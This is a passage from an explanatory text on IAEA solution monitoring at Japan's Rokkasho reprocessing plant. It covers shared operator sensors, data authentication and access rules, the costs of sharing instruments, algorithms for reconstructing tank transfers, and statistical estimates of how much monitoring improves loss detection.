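SMMS-1 is independent of the operator only from the gauge onward, because the tank and the dip tubes still belong to the plant (Plenteda, Alessandrello and colleagues, 2014, *Hardware and Software Upgrade for the Solution Measurement and Monitor System*). Even a perfect gauge would give a wrong level if its dip tube were faulty, as the trouble with the input tank's sheaths showed.

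A dip tube also works properly only while air flows through it at a suitable rate, so additional instruments check the airflow on the two most critical vessels, the input and output accountability tanks. Another instrument measures the absolute pressure in the vapor above the liquid in the plutonium evaporator.

In SMMS-2, the operator's sensor turns a pressure or temperature into an electrical signal that the operator uses to run the plant. A splitter sends a copy of this signal to an inspectors' cabinet in the same building. The operator's control system works as before, and the inspectors do not need a second sensor. SMMS-2 also includes neutron detectors mounted on the solvent-extraction equipment. They respond to radiation from the material inside, so they do not depend on a liquid level.

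The SMMS-1 cabinets contain small industrial computers that read the gauges and ordinary PCs that collect the results. The PCs also check whether the equipment is working and store the data temporarily before sending them on, so a short network failure need not leave a gap in the record. The readings from both parts of the system go into a common database. The Solution Monitoring Software then calculates volumes, looks for events and raises alarms. Inspectors use it in their office at the plant.

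*Installation of inspection data collection system at RRP* (2004), a report from the Nuclear Material Control Center in Tokyo, dates the installation of the inspection cabinets and the data server to 2003. The signal, network and power cables followed in 2004. Safeguards at the plant formally began on March 31, 2006, when the test campaigns with spent fuel started.

Parts of the system needed renewal within about ten years of that installation. At an IAEA symposium in October 2014, Plenteda and colleagues presented an upgrade of the SMMS-1 data-collection hardware and of the software in the cabinets. The new version had several levels of redundancy, so that one failed component would be less likely to stop the measurements. It also let staff calibrate the pressure gauges in place with a portable system. An unattended system ages even when the plant is not reprocessing fuel. If the plant opens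 in March 2027 as planned, more than 12 years will have passed since that presentation and more than 22 since the cables were installed.

Tank monitoring is one part of the safeguards equipment at Rokkasho, which includes more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems and about 70 surveillance cameras. Ehinger and Johnson (2009) say the plant has so much equipment partly because of its location. When the Tokai plant was running, the IAEA kept one inspector there on each of three shifts. Rokkasho is farther from the agency's offices, so the agency relied more on equipment that could run unattended. *Designing and Operating for Safeguards* (Johnson and Ehinger 2010) calls process monitoring the "center piece" of the safeguards approach at Rokkasho.

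### Checking a borrowed signal

About seven in every eight monitored vessels at Rokkasho depend on sensors that the operator owns and maintains, in places the operator controls. This is awkward because the inspectors are checking the operator's own statements. Splitting a sensor's signal between the operator and the inspectors doesn't provide an independent measurement. If the sensor reads 2% too high, both receive the same wrong number, so their agreement doesn't show that the reading is correct.

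Inspectors therefore have to authenticate the data. Ehinger and Johnson define authentication as gaining assurance that data came from a known source and that nobody has altered, removed or substituted them. For unattended systems, they ask for the level of assurance that banks and intelligence services expect for their sensitive information.

Some of the protection is physical. Tamper-indicating enclosures and seals may not stop a determined person from opening a cabinet, but they are meant to leave evidence if someone does. Conduit protects the cables, and cameras or motion sensors can monitor the equipment. Inspectors can also test the cables, for example with an optical reflectometer, which sends a pulse of light down a fiber and times the reflections to locate joints and breaks.

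A computer can also encrypt the readings, so that only people with the right key can read them. It can add a digital signature, which it calculates from the reading and a secret key. If anyone changes the reading afterward, the signature no longer matches. But a signature protects a reading only after the computer has signed it, so it cannot show that the sensor measured the pressure correctly.

To confirm that a gauge's readings are true, inspectors need a separate measurement. The precision gauges at Tokai had test ports where the IAEA could connect its own reference manometer to measure the same pressure as the installed gauge. Inspectors could check the gauge and the data line together by comparing the manometer's reading with the number that reached the central computer. Ehinger and Johnson list portable pressure gauges among the authentication methods for shared systems like those at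 Rokkasho.

Comparing the volume sent from one tank with the volume received in the next also tests the sensors, because a sensor that has drifted will usually give readings that don't match those from neighboring tanks. The comparison is most convincing when one of the two tanks has an IAEA gauge, because the readings then come from instruments with different owners. Measurements from the 12 SMMS-1 vessels therefore also provide a check on the tanks connected to them.

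Random sampling and short-notice visits supplement the fixed instruments by bringing an inspector to the plant at a time the operator did not choose. Even with all this equipment, Ehinger and Johnson call the observations of well-trained inspectors the most valuable resource at the plant.

Tank readings do not give the concentration of plutonium, so inspectors need samples of the liquid, and the only practical way to get them is through the operator's automatic sampling system. Small containers travel through a network of aluminum pipes at 20 meters a second, pick up liquid at one of 23 sampling benches and go on to the laboratory. The IAEA installed its own detectors along the route to track each of the inspectors' containers and record how long it takes to get from one point to the next. The agency can also confirm that the sample came from the right vessel.

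The IAEA had planned to use the operator's instrument for measuring plutonium in waste drums but could not justify the cost of authenticating it. Inspectors instead measure randomly chosen drums with gamma-ray equipment that they share with the state but not with the operator.

### Who sees the data, and when

Besides authenticating the data that inspectors receive from the tanks, the IAEA has to control what data the operator receives. Under its policy, neither the operator nor the state should normally receive the agency's verification data until the operator has submitted its declaration.

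Suppose the operator's records show that a tank holds 300 liters, while the inspectors measure 297. If the operator declares 300, the inspectors have a discrepancy of 3 liters to investigate. If the operator sees the inspectors' figure first, it might declare 297, and the discrepancy would disappear unexplained. This could happen without dishonesty, since a conscientious accountant who sees a more precise measurement may well correct the books to match it. The comparison would still lose its value, because the two numbers would no longer be independent.

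The rule also means the operator has to report quickly, because inspectors who want to find a loss within a month can't wait weeks for a declaration. Johnson and Ehinger conclude that the operator's safeguards office needs real-time access to operating and accounting data, and that declarations have to include schedules and operational information as well as quantities.

Sharing instruments weakens the separation. When the signal is split, the operator already has the sensor reading, so the IAEA can withhold only its own analysis and its other measurements. The 1999 system at Tokai also sent the latest readings to one of the operator's computers, which displayed them as graphs. Ehinger and Johnson recommend, among other methods for joint systems, delaying access for the operator and the state.

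Japan is both the IAEA's partner and the party under inspection. It has its own safeguards inspectors, who check the operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, and use much of the same equipment as the IAEA, but the IAEA's task is to verify Japan's declarations. Ehinger and Johnson therefore require assurance that the state could not work with the operator and use its knowledge of the systems and data to defeat the IAEA's checks or its investigation of a discrepancy.

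This requirement makes an investigation more informative, because the people who have to explain a discrepancy do not know in advance exactly what the inspectors have found. It does not imply that anyone suspects Japan.

The Tokai system used passwords to deal with part of this problem. Changing stored measurements or reaching the program's source code required a special two-part password. The state kept one part and the IAEA kept the other, so neither the state nor an IAEA inspector could make changes alone. The everyday accounts of the state, the IAEA and the operator could only copy data.

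Parties that jointly control the record must still agree on who may see it. For the shared laboratory at Rokkasho, Ehinger and Johnson call for procedures that let each party reach its own results, including rules on sharing data with the state. They also want outside experts to test every monitoring system for vulnerabilities, whether or not the IAEA shares it.

Another decision is how much information should leave the plant. Burr, DeMuth and colleagues (2012), in *Status Report for Development of Advanced Process Monitoring Concepts for IAEA Safeguards*, set out the three levels in the IAEA's policy on remote monitoring:

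- **Level 1, equipment health:** whether the monitoring system is working. The message may be as simple as "OK" or "not OK", or it may identify a failed component or suspected tampering.
- **Level 2, summary data:** the same information plus, for example, the number of events that the system has recorded. This helps inspectors prepare for a visit.
- **Level 3, detailed data:** everything in the first two levels plus measurements, pictures and reports from electronic seals, which inspectors use to reach their conclusions.

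A Level 2 message might report that a tank made four transfers on Tuesday, but an analyst in Vienna would need Level 3 data to tell whether all the liquid arrived. Level 1 reports on the health of the instruments are still useful, because a broken instrument in an unattended cabinet could otherwise go unnoticed until somebody looked at the data. Ehinger and Johnson wanted these reports to be detailed enough for technicians at headquarters to guide an inspector through a repair.

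More detail creates more problems with security and commercial secrecy. Burr and colleagues list protecting proprietary data, handling the volume of readings and authenticating operators' signals among the issues that still needed work in 2012. They expected that much of the processing would have to happen at the plant. They also note that the IAEA has historically lacked full access to process-control data because operators regarded it as proprietary. The first Tokai system had met the same objection thirty years earlier.

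### What sharing cost

The expert forum that met from 1988 to 1992 preferred independent instruments in principle. Because money and space were limited, it accepted the operator's instruments as long as inspectors could authenticate them. *Safeguards Lessons Learned from the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant*, a conference paper from Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited and the American arm of the French nuclear company Orano, describes how the operator studied and adopted split signals. The operator also hoped to reduce installation and later maintenance costs by building inspection needs into the process design.

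Ehinger and Johnson call sharing "a difficult and expensive endeavor". Most of the systems at Rokkasho were designed with few or no authentication features, and adding them later raised the total cost significantly. They think earlier consultation and proper vulnerability testing would have avoided this.

The IAEA needed software to bring together measurements, laboratory results and operator declarations, but the design of this software also started "much too late". By then the operator had to make costly changes to the format of its declarations and the way it transmitted data. Johnson and Ehinger write that all three parties learned how frustrating it is to design data systems when the plant is almost complete.

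The 2009 report concludes that the project might have been more practical and less expensive if the IAEA had owned and controlled the measuring equipment. The 2010 paper similarly states that solely owned systems "may be a better choice when possible". This criticism carries weight because both authors, Johnson and Ehinger, had helped to create the project. *Safeguards for Reprocessing*, by Cohen, recounts that Johnson spent 11 years as a chemist at Hanford, an American nuclear site, before she went to the IAEA. She later helped to develop the approach for Rokkasho. Ehinger was the lead author of a 2004 paper on the plant's solution monitoring.

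They give no cost figures, however, and their evidence is mostly about badly planned sharing. Inspectors who share a sensor save the price of a second one but have to pay for authentication. Sharing might have been much cheaper if the designers had included authentication from the start. The experience at Rokkasho is therefore strong evidence against adding authentication afterward, but weaker evidence that separate instruments would cost less in a plant designed for sharing.

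The IAEA's equipment could never have been completely separate from the operator's. Dip tubes are hard to add once the cell is closed and radioactive, so in SMMS-1 the IAEA connected its gauges to the operator's tubes. Extending this to 80 more vessels would have required space for the gauges, access to the tubes and a great deal of calibration. At Tokai, Ehinger and Johnson learned that installing data lines in a finished plant is also "nearly impossible". They accept that physical constraints will always force the parties to share some systems.

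Money also limits independence. Johnson and Ehinger write that the IAEA cannot afford all the accountancy and safeguards systems for a large commercial reprocessing plant, so the state and the operator have to contribute. The IAEA, the Japanese government and the operator shared the funding of the Rokkasho project. Shared funding is compatible with Johnson and Ehinger's preference for independent instruments, because the party that pays for a gauge need not control it. A state could in principle pay for instruments that only the IAEA can open, although it could not then use them itself.

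Ehinger and Johnson's main advice is to start early, but Rokkasho shows that an early start is not enough. The IAEA began work on the plant in 1987 and received preliminary design information at a very early stage, but it could not yet say what equipment it needed because it had not decided how to safeguard such a plant. The operator's contracts made the design hard to change. Five different people led the IAEA's project between 1991 and 2006, which probably made the work harder. The designers needed a list of requirements before they settled the layout, and the IAEA had no earlier plant of this size to base one on.

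The IAEA has had more to draw on at J-MOX, the plant being built next door to turn plutonium from Rokkasho into reactor fuel. The agency set up a safeguards project for J-MOX in 2005. *J-MOX Project*, by Chew, Emmer and colleagues, describes how the agency, the Japanese government and the operator are installing the safeguards systems during construction.

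## How are movements between tanks reconstructed from the readings?

The inspectors' office at Rokkasho receives the tank readings as long lists of pressures, temperatures and times. Even at one reading a minute, 90 vessels would produce about 130,000 sets of readings a day. In *Change Detection Using Wavelets in Solution Monitoring Data for Nuclear Safeguards*, Longo, Burr and Myers (2013) do not expect inspectors to review such data routinely. Software has to turn the readings into a list of events, such as "tank A sent 1,000 liters to tank B on Tuesday morning", and flag the events that look unusual.

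At Rokkasho, the Solution Monitoring Software reconstructs movements between tanks from the readings. Ehinger and Johnson describe its functions but not its formulas. Engineers and statisticians working on the same problem have published their methods in more detail, though they tested them mostly on simulated data or at other plants.

### Labeling what a tank is doing

A monitoring program first discards isolated readings that no real tank could produce and averages out some of the fluctuation that the bubbles cause. It then uses the tank's calibration to convert the pressures to volume and mass.

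A graph of a typical tank's volume over time consists mostly of straight segments. The line is level when no liquid enters or leaves, rises while the tank fills and falls while it empties. Safeguards specialists call the level segments wait mode, because the contents should stay constant, and the rising and falling segments transfer mode. During wait mode, the operator may also draw a sample or mix the liquid. Mixing makes the readings fluctuate.

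A European program called DAI can assign these labels. *Advanced Solution Monitoring* (Janssens-Maenhout, Dechamp and Dzbikowicz, 2006) describes how DAI moves a short window along the readings and measures the slope inside it. For each kind of behavior, the user sets a typical slope, upper and lower limits around that slope, and limits on how long the behavior should last. When the slope enters the range for filling, DAI marks the start of a filling. It also checks the order of events. If a tank that has filled and waited does something other than empty, DAI raises an alarm, abandons that cycle and resumes at a recognizable point in the next one.

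Inspectors used DAI at La Hague, the large French reprocessing plant, and the IAEA chose it for Tokai. Japanese inspectors bought it for a test facility where they were preparing for Rokkasho. The facility moved some liquid by siphon, which produces a curve on the graph instead of a straight line, so the developers had to add a new pattern. They calculated the expected slope from the tube's dimensions and friction and the difference in height between the tanks. In 2006 they still planned to add patterns for air-lift pumps, mixing and evaporation. A program like this therefore has to be adapted considerably to each plant before its alarms are useful.

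### Finding the start and end of a transfer

The program calculates how much liquid moved by taking the difference between the volumes at the start and end of the transfer, so it must identify both times correctly. If it marks the end of a steady transfer halfway through, it misses half the liquid. Marking the end a little late is less serious, because the volume should no longer be changing unless another event has already begun.

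Noise makes these moments hard to find. Longo and colleagues represent each reading as

measured volume = true volume × (1 + relative error) + fixed error

In the main simulations, the relative error has a standard deviation of 1.5% and the fixed error a standard deviation of 1 unit of volume. These errors are far larger than those of the precision gauges on Rokkasho's 12 key vessels, so the simulations test the reconstruction method under harsher conditions than it would face on those tanks.

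Smoothing reduces the noise but also rounds off the corners of the graph, which are what the program needs to find. Burr and Longo (2013), in *Signal Estimation Using Wavelet Analysis of Solution Monitoring Data for Nuclear Safeguards*, compared several methods on simulated tank data:

| Smoothing method | Error near change points | Error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Local averaging | 3.60 | 0.31 |
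| Haar wavelets, which compare blocks of readings | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| Straight lines between change points | 0.14 | 0.07 |

Straight lines did best by a wide margin, but the comparison favored them because the simulated volumes were made of straight lines. A practical drawback is that the program needs the locations of the change points before it can fit the lines.

Burr, Suzuki and colleagues (2011), in *Signal estimation and change detection in tank data for nuclear safeguards*, looked for changes in the tank data in two steps. First, any reasonably good smoother roughly locates the changes. The program then fits straight lines around each rough location, looking for one change point at a time. On the real and simulated data they examined, this method worked better than the alternatives, and searching for several change points at once gave worse results.

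The simplest way to roughly locate a change is to subtract each reading from the next and look for large differences. This works for abrupt changes but can miss gradual ones. Suppose a tank fills by 1 liter per reading and each reading has 1.8 liters of noise. The average difference between neighboring readings is 1 liter, but the noise in that difference is about 2.5 liters, so the filling does not stand out. If the program instead compares the average of eight readings with the average of the next eight, the difference is 8 liters and the noise is only 0.9 liters.

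Haar wavelets make this kind of comparison with blocks of various lengths. Longo and colleagues recommend a setting that corresponds to two blocks of eight readings. In repeated sets of 1,000 simulations with gradual transfers, simple differencing began to find the wrong number of transfers when the fixed error reached about 1 unit and the relative error about 3%. Haar wavelets still found the right number up to about 8 units and 12%. Errors in real data typically range up to about 2 units and 3%, so differencing could fail under ordinary conditions.

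No method tested was reliable enough when it also had to work out the number of change points. One general-purpose program found only two of the four change points in a simple cycle of filling and emptying. The method that solved this problem relies on the fact that each transfer has one start and one end. It uses wavelets to find the region of the transfer, then looks for exactly two change points there.

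To refine each point, the program fits a line with a single bend:

volume = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − θ)

Here t is the time and θ is the time of the bend. The slope is b before the bend and b + c after it. The program tries different values of θ and keeps the one that gives the best fit. It gives less weight to readings at high volumes, because the relative error makes them noisier.

The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) errors that Longo and colleagues found, in time steps. Each simulated transfer lasted ten steps.

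| Moment | First estimate | Refined with a single bend | Refined with wavelets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling starts | 1.0 | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| Filling ends | 5.3 | 0.22 | 1.7 |
| Emptying starts | 3.9 | 0.23 | 1.0 |
| Emptying ends | 2.0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |

The first estimates are worst at the end of filling and the start of emptying, when the tank is full. The error there reaches 5.3 steps, more than half the length of the transfer. After refinement with a single bend, the errors are small everywhere, and the program placed the start of filling on exactly the right step in 99.5% of runs. Readings from real tanks are harder to interpret. An operator may interrupt a transfer and resume it later, and if readings are too far apart, a tank can reach its highest level and start to empty between two of them.

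### Two kinds of check

After identifying the events, the Solution Monitoring Software checks them in two ways. It compares each tank with its own past behavior, which Ehinger and Johnson call auto-correlation, and it compares the tanks at the two ends of a transfer, which they call cross-correlation.

To compare a tank's behavior with its past behavior, the software uses a reference signature, a record of what normally happens in that tank. A signature might show that the tank fills in 40 minutes, waits three hours while the operator mixes and samples the liquid, and empties in an hour. If a new cycle takes much longer or omits a step, the software raises an alarm, even if no liquid is missing. The comparison only works if the operator follows a regular routine. Ehinger and Johnson conclude from Tokai that the operator has to establish standard procedures whose patterns software can recognize.

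The comparison between tanks produces a number, the transfer difference:

transfer difference = amount that left the sender − amount that arrived in the receiver

The software can calculate it for volume or for mass. A positive difference means that less liquid seems to have arrived than was sent.

Tanks that receive and send at the same time complicate the calculation. Suppose a tank receives 1,000 liters over 30 minutes while feeding 5 liters a minute to the next stage. Its volume rises by only 850 liters, so the software has to add back the 150 liters that left. A 1% error in the estimated outflow changes the transfer difference by 1.5 liters. If the software marks the end of the transfer one minute late, the volume has already fallen by another 5 liters, which the software also has to correct for.

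For a tank in wait mode, the corresponding number is the wait-mode residual:

wait-mode residual = measured change during the wait − expected change

The expected change is usually zero, or a small loss if solution is known to evaporate from the tank. Most of the calibration error cancels, because both measurements are taken at nearly the same level in the same tank. A transfer difference combines measurements from two tanks at several levels, so calibration errors matter much more.

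### When is a difference too large?

Suppose the sender loses 1,000.0 liters and the receiver gains 998.9 liters. The transfer difference is 1.1 liters. In past transfers between these tanks, the differences averaged zero and had a standard deviation of 0.8 liters, so this one is about 1.4 standard deviations from the average. If the alarm limit is three standard deviations, or 2.4 liters, this difference doesn't trigger an alarm.

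Now suppose that the difference averages 1.1 liters over 50 transfers. The standard error of that average is

0.8 / √50 = 0.113 liters

The average is 9.7 standard errors from zero (1.1 / 0.113), so chance is no longer a plausible explanation, even if none of the 50 transfers raised an alarm on its own. Page's test, the running score that inspectors can apply to material balances, would also detect a persistent difference like this.

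Over the 50 transfers, the shortfall adds up to 55 liters. At the concentration of the dissolved fuel that leaked at Thorp, that volume would contain about 130 g of plutonium. At the concentration of Tokai's purified solution, the same volume would contain 9.9 kg, more than a significant quantity.

But perhaps no liquid is missing. If a calibration error makes the receiver's measurements 0.11% low, 1,000.0 liters will appear as 998.9 liters every time. Inspectors therefore have to rule out a calibration bias before they treat the difference of 9.7 standard errors as evidence of a loss.

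The next transfer can help show whether the receiver reads low or liquid went missing before reaching it. Suppose the receiver sends the whole batch to a third tank that measures accurately. If the receiver reads low, it will seem to have sent 998.9 liters while the third tank gains 1,000.0, a transfer difference of −1.1 liters. If the liquid went missing earlier, the second difference will be close to zero. The two transfers may use different parts of the calibration curve, so inspectors may still need a reference gauge or a new calibration to be sure.

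Inspectors can also check the mass, which does not change when the solution cools and shrinks. A temperature drop of 1.6 °C would account for the missing 1.1 liters.

If the difference has always been about 1.1 liters, the software can subtract this historical average from new results. This removes a constant bias, but it would also remove a constant loss that began before the records did. Inspectors therefore need independent reasons to trust the baseline period. The correction also cannot remove a bias that develops later, for example from deposits in a dip tube.

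### Learning the normal spread

The standard deviation of 0.8 liters in the example is optimistic. Longo and colleagues report that transfer differences in real data scatter about 5 to 10 times as much as would be expected from calibration studies and international targets for measurement accuracy. They attribute this to insufficient smoothing, badly marked events and real variation in the process. With a spread 5 to 10 times larger, the example's average difference of 1.1 liters over 50 transfers would be only one to two standard errors from zero.

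A precise gauge does not guarantee a precise transfer difference. In simulations that include marking errors and variations in the process, the spread in that difference is about 7% of the volume for a transfer between two tanks that work in batches, or 70 liters on a transfer of 1,000 liters. It rises to 11% when the receiving tank also feeds the next stage continuously. These percentages are illustrative and were not measured at Rokkasho.

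Each tank, and each pair of connected tanks, has its own normal spread, which the software has to estimate from past operation. About 100 waits or transfers seem to be enough, while 30 are too few. If Rokkasho's input tank handles 10 cubic meters at a time, at the concentration of the fuel at Thorp, it would need about 280 batches to process a year's plutonium at full capacity. Collecting 100 batches would then take more than four months, and longer at a plant that is just starting up. The test campaigns from 2006 to 2008 provide some history, but equipment and procedures may have changed since then.

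The errors do not always follow a bell curve. If a pipe sometimes keeps a little liquid and sometimes releases it, the transfer differences form separate clusters. An alarm limit that assumes a bell curve will then produce more or fewer false alarms than intended. In one set of simulations, a limit intended to give false alarms in 1% of cases gave them in about 3% of waits in the input tank but only 0.1% of transfers from it. Setting the limit separately for each tank avoids much of this problem if there is enough past data.

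### Innocent causes

Many odd readings come from real movements of liquid or from the way the instruments respond, rather than from missing material.

| Cause | Effect on the readings | What helps to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaporation | Mass falls slowly during a wait | The tank's usual rate of loss |
| Condensation | Mass rises slowly during a wait | Temperatures and past behavior |
| Heating or cooling | Volume changes but mass stays nearly constant | Comparison of volume and mass |
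| Liquid held in pipes or pumps | One transfer comes up short and a later one has too much | The average over many transfers |
| Mixing with air | Level and density readings jump about | Readings before and after mixing |
| Recirculation | Measured volume shifts while liquid flows through the loop | Mass, and readings after the flow stops |
| Instrument fault | Readings become erratic or impossible | Equipment-health data and neighboring tanks |

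Liquid in the pipes is especially troublesome for individual transfers. The pipes between tanks usually have no gauges. If 3 liters stay in a pipe after one transfer and flow into the receiving tank during the next, the amount sent minus the amount received is 3 liters too high for the first transfer and 3 liters too low for the second. These errors cancel in the total, but an alarm limit that is too narrow would flag both transfers.

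Wider limits reduce both false alarms and sensitivity, but a better model of harmless changes can avoid some of this trade-off. If a warm tank normally loses 0.1 liters a day through evaporation, the software can subtract that amount and keep a narrow limit around the result. It needs the tank's temperature to do this, though, and evaporation rates vary.

### From an alarm to an explanation

Inspectors also compare the reconstructed events with the schedule and quantities in the operator's declaration. JAEA's *Continuous Monitoring of Nuclear Material* describes comparing declared and actual tank levels as an important role of solution monitoring. For example, if the operator declares that tank A will send 1,000 liters to tank B at ten o'clock, the readings may show a different amount, time or destination, or no transfer at all.

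Inspectors need the operator's declared schedule to recognize an unexpected transfer. If tank A sends 1,000 liters to tank B and all of it arrives, the transfer difference is zero whether or not the operator declared the transfer. An undeclared transfer may just be a late change of plan, so Ehinger and Johnson want the inspectors' system to flag schedule changes automatically, along with discrepancies in the data, completed actions and equipment problems.

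They also want inspectors to be able to "drill down" from a summary to the data behind it. An inspector who receives an alarm about a transfer can open the graphs for both tanks and check whether the software marked the start and end correctly. The pressure readings may show a blocked dip tube, and the equipment-health record may show a failed gauge. If the data don't explain the alarm, the inspector can ask the operator, check the operating records or request a sample.

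Software can suggest explanations too. Euan Miller, an engineer at the University of Glasgow, designed a system for this with support from Britain's program of assistance to the IAEA. His 2001 paper, *Inverse Modelling Requirements for a Nuclear Materials Safeguards Tool*, describes a simulation of the plant that runs alongside the real one. It estimates flow rates from the changing tank levels, because flow meters in the radioactive pipework are expensive to maintain and operators discourage them. When the simulation and the readings differ, the program lists possible causes in order of probability.

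The user has to supply these probabilities, and they are subjective. Several causes can also produce the same readings, so the top-ranked explanation may fit the data perfectly and still be wrong. An inspector can use the ranking to decide what to check first, but it doesn't justify ending the investigation. Miller had tested very similar algorithms on real data, but he could test the complete system only on a hypothetical plant. He thought it unlikely that anyone would use the system in that form.

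Over longer periods, small errors accumulate and the simulation drifts from the real plant, until it places plutonium in the wrong tanks. Miller's program then checks whether a measurement bias in one of the tanks could explain the drift. If it finds none, it calculates how much plutonium it would have to move between the simulated tanks to match the readings. A large amount suggests that something happened in the plant that the simulation did not include.

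## How much does solution monitoring improve the chance of detecting a loss?

Tank readings could improve detection in two ways. They could reduce the error in the material balance, so that a smaller MUF (the gap between the books and the measurements) stands out. They could also give inspectors another test, which might catch a loss that the balance misses. Researchers have estimated both effects, almost always with simulated plants. The results range from no improvement to a 91% chance of detecting 8 kg of plutonium within a month.

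### Reducing the error in the balance

Statisticians at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico studied how solution monitoring affects the balance while Rokkasho was under construction. In *Simulation and Analysis of Plutonium Reprocessing Plant Data*, Burr, Coulter and Wangen simulated a plant from the input accountability tank through separation, purification and an evaporator to the output accountability tank. To keep the calculation manageable, they assumed that the liquid in every tank was perfectly mixed. A related Los Alamos paper, *Solution monitoring*, used a program called FACSIM to simulate data for Rokkasho, with a simple system of 3 tanks and a more realistic one of 15.

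Solution monitoring helps mainly by correcting errors that repeat. Suppose a tank sends 300 batches a year to a second tank. Each volume measurement has a random error of 2 liters, and the first tank's calibration adds a constant error of 1 liter relative to the second. Over the year, the random errors in the first tank's measurements add up to about 35 liters (2 × √300), and the constant error adds up to 300 liters.

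Subtracting the average difference in past transfers removes most of the constant error. That average has a standard error of about 0.28 liters over 100 transfers in which nothing went missing, so about 0.28 liters of constant error remains per batch, or 85 liters a year. The total error falls from 302 liters to about 92.

The Los Alamos report *Enhanced safeguards via solution monitoring* finds that, under certain assumptions, monitoring reduces the standard deviation (σ) of a whole plant's annual plutonium balance from about 17 kg to about 4 kg. The smallest loss detectable with 95% probability (3.29σ) therefore falls from 56 kg to 13 kg. For a loss of 8 kg, the chance of an alarm rises from 12% to 64%, with a 5% false-alarm rate in both cases.

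This is a large improvement, but it still misses the IAEA's goal. Detecting 8 kg with 95% probability requires a σ of about 2.4 kg, and a yearly balance comes too late for the one-month limit. The starting error of 17 kg was also favorable, at only 0.27% of Rokkasho's planned yearly throughput. The IAEA's expected figure of 1% would give an error of 64 kg. If monitoring reduced that error by the same proportion, σ would be 15 kg and the smallest reliably detectable loss would be about 50 kg.

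Measuring liquid is also only one source of the error. Suzuki and Demuth (2011), in *Proliferation Risk Assessment for Large Reprocessing Facilities with Simulation and Modeling*, simulated the balance at a plant that reprocesses 800 tonnes of fuel a year, the same capacity as Rokkasho. Measuring the quantity of solution accounted for only about 25% of the balance's variance (σ²), while taking samples accounted for 54% and analyzing them for 21%. Perfect measurements of quantity would therefore have reduced σ by only about 13%.

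Going from 17 kg to 4 kg, by contrast, requires removing about 94% of the variance. Suzuki and Demuth's breakdown is for a 30-day balance, and constant calibration errors matter more over a year, so the two results are not strictly comparable. Still, a reduction as large as the one at Los Alamos seems to require a plant where correctable errors cause most of the variance.

Burr and colleagues point out that the correction also needs a baseline of past transfers without losses. The Los Alamos report says that such a reduction in σ will not always be possible.

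For every case, the report makes the more modest claim that monitoring can confirm whether inspectors have the right value for σ. If inspectors believe σ is 4 kg but it is really 8 kg, their false-alarm rate is about 21% instead of 5%. If they believe it is 8 kg but it is really 4 kg, they set the threshold too high, and their chance of detecting an 8 kg loss falls from 64% to 10%.

Tank readings can also make balances more frequent. Burr, Hamada and colleagues (2015), in *Hybrid Statistical Testing for Nuclear Material Accounting Data and/or Process Monitoring Data*, explain that Thorp measured plutonium concentrations too rarely to draw up a full balance every week. The plant therefore estimated concentrations from the density of the solution and used the estimates to draw up approximate balances about once a day. These estimates help to show trends, but they are not measurements of plutonium.

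### Adding another test

Suppose a certain loss has a 0.3 chance of setting off an alarm in the balance and a 0.6 chance of setting one off in the tank readings. The balance misses the loss with a probability of 0.7 and the tank readings miss it with a probability of 0.4. If the tests are independent, both miss it with a probability of 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, so the chance of at least one alarm is 0.72. In general,

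P(combined) = 1 − (1 − P(balance)) × (1 − P(monitoring))

False alarms combine in the same way. If each test has a false-alarm rate of 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0975. Part of the apparent improvement therefore comes from raising more alarms overall. For a fair comparison, the combined rate should stay at 0.05, so the rate for each test must fall to 0.0253. That raises each alarm threshold from 1.645 to 1.95 standard deviations.

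The formula fails when the tests share instruments, because an error that hides a loss from one test may also hide it from the other. In the example, if the tank readings detected every loss that the balance detected, the combined chance would be only 0.6. This is a concern at Rokkasho because the balance uses volumes from the input and output accountability tanks, and the monitoring system covers the same two tanks.

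In a 2012 status report, Burr and colleagues tried to calculate what process monitoring adds to accountancy. Process monitoring includes solution monitoring and other sensors, such as flow meters. In the report's simplest example, a plant loses 8 kg of plutonium over 30 days. The balance has a σ of 8 kg, which gives it a 0.258 chance of detecting the loss.

The other test in the example uses a flow meter at one point in the process. About 1,200 kg of plutonium passes through the meter in 30 days, so a 1% error is 12 kg, and the test has a 0.165 chance of detecting the loss. The chance that at least one of the two tests detects the loss is 0.380, but the false-alarm rate rises to 0.0975. When the researchers brought that rate back to 0.05, the combined chance of detection fell to 0.254, slightly worse than with the balance alone.

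This disappointing result is partly due to the alarm rule. The alarm is raised only if at least one test result is high enough by itself, so two moderately high results don't raise it, even though together they would be suspicious. Inspectors could instead average the two estimates of the loss, giving more weight to the more precise one. The table compares the report's results with a calculation of what averaging would achieve. The total false-alarm rate is 0.05 in every case.

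| Flow meter error | Balance alone | Alarm from either test | Weighted average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.258 | 0.254 | 0.33 |
| 0.5% | 0.258 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| 0.25% | 0.258 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

The balance covers the whole area, but the meter responds only to a loss at one point. If the loss happened elsewhere, averaging in the meter's normal reading would weaken the evidence from the balance. With the 1% meter, the chance of detecting such a loss would fall from 0.258 to 0.21.

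Precision makes a much larger difference than either rule. The gauges on Rokkasho's key tanks reached a precision of 0.05% during commissioning, which would be only 0.6 kg in this example. But transfer differences in real data scatter 5 to 10 times as much as would be expected from calibration studies. If the extra error persisted all month, it would be 3 to 6 kg, the same as for flow meters with errors of 0.25% and 0.5%. If it varied at random between transfers, it would mostly average out and the chance of detection would be higher. Both estimates assume that inspectors know the plutonium concentration.

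The example depends just as much on the error in the balance. The 2012 report cites Suzuki and Demuth for its σ of 8 kg, but their example for an 800-tonne plant implies about 3.5 kg. With that figure, the balance alone has a 74% chance of detecting the loss. Suzuki and Demuth combine this with a 65% chance of detection by process monitoring and get 91%. However, they assumed the 65% to demonstrate the calculation and did not correct the result for the extra false alarms.

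### More detailed simulations

The 2012 report also describes simulations of an 8 kg loss at a larger plant, which processes 53 kg of plutonium a day. At one stage, a loss over 15 days changed the density of the solution by 0.24%, while the same loss spread over 90 days changed it by only 0.04%. The differences between density readings and laboratory measurements at Tokai had a standard deviation of 0.14%, so a single reading might hint at the faster loss but not the slower one. Inspectors would have to combine many readings to detect the slower loss, and a small drift in the gauge could look like that loss.

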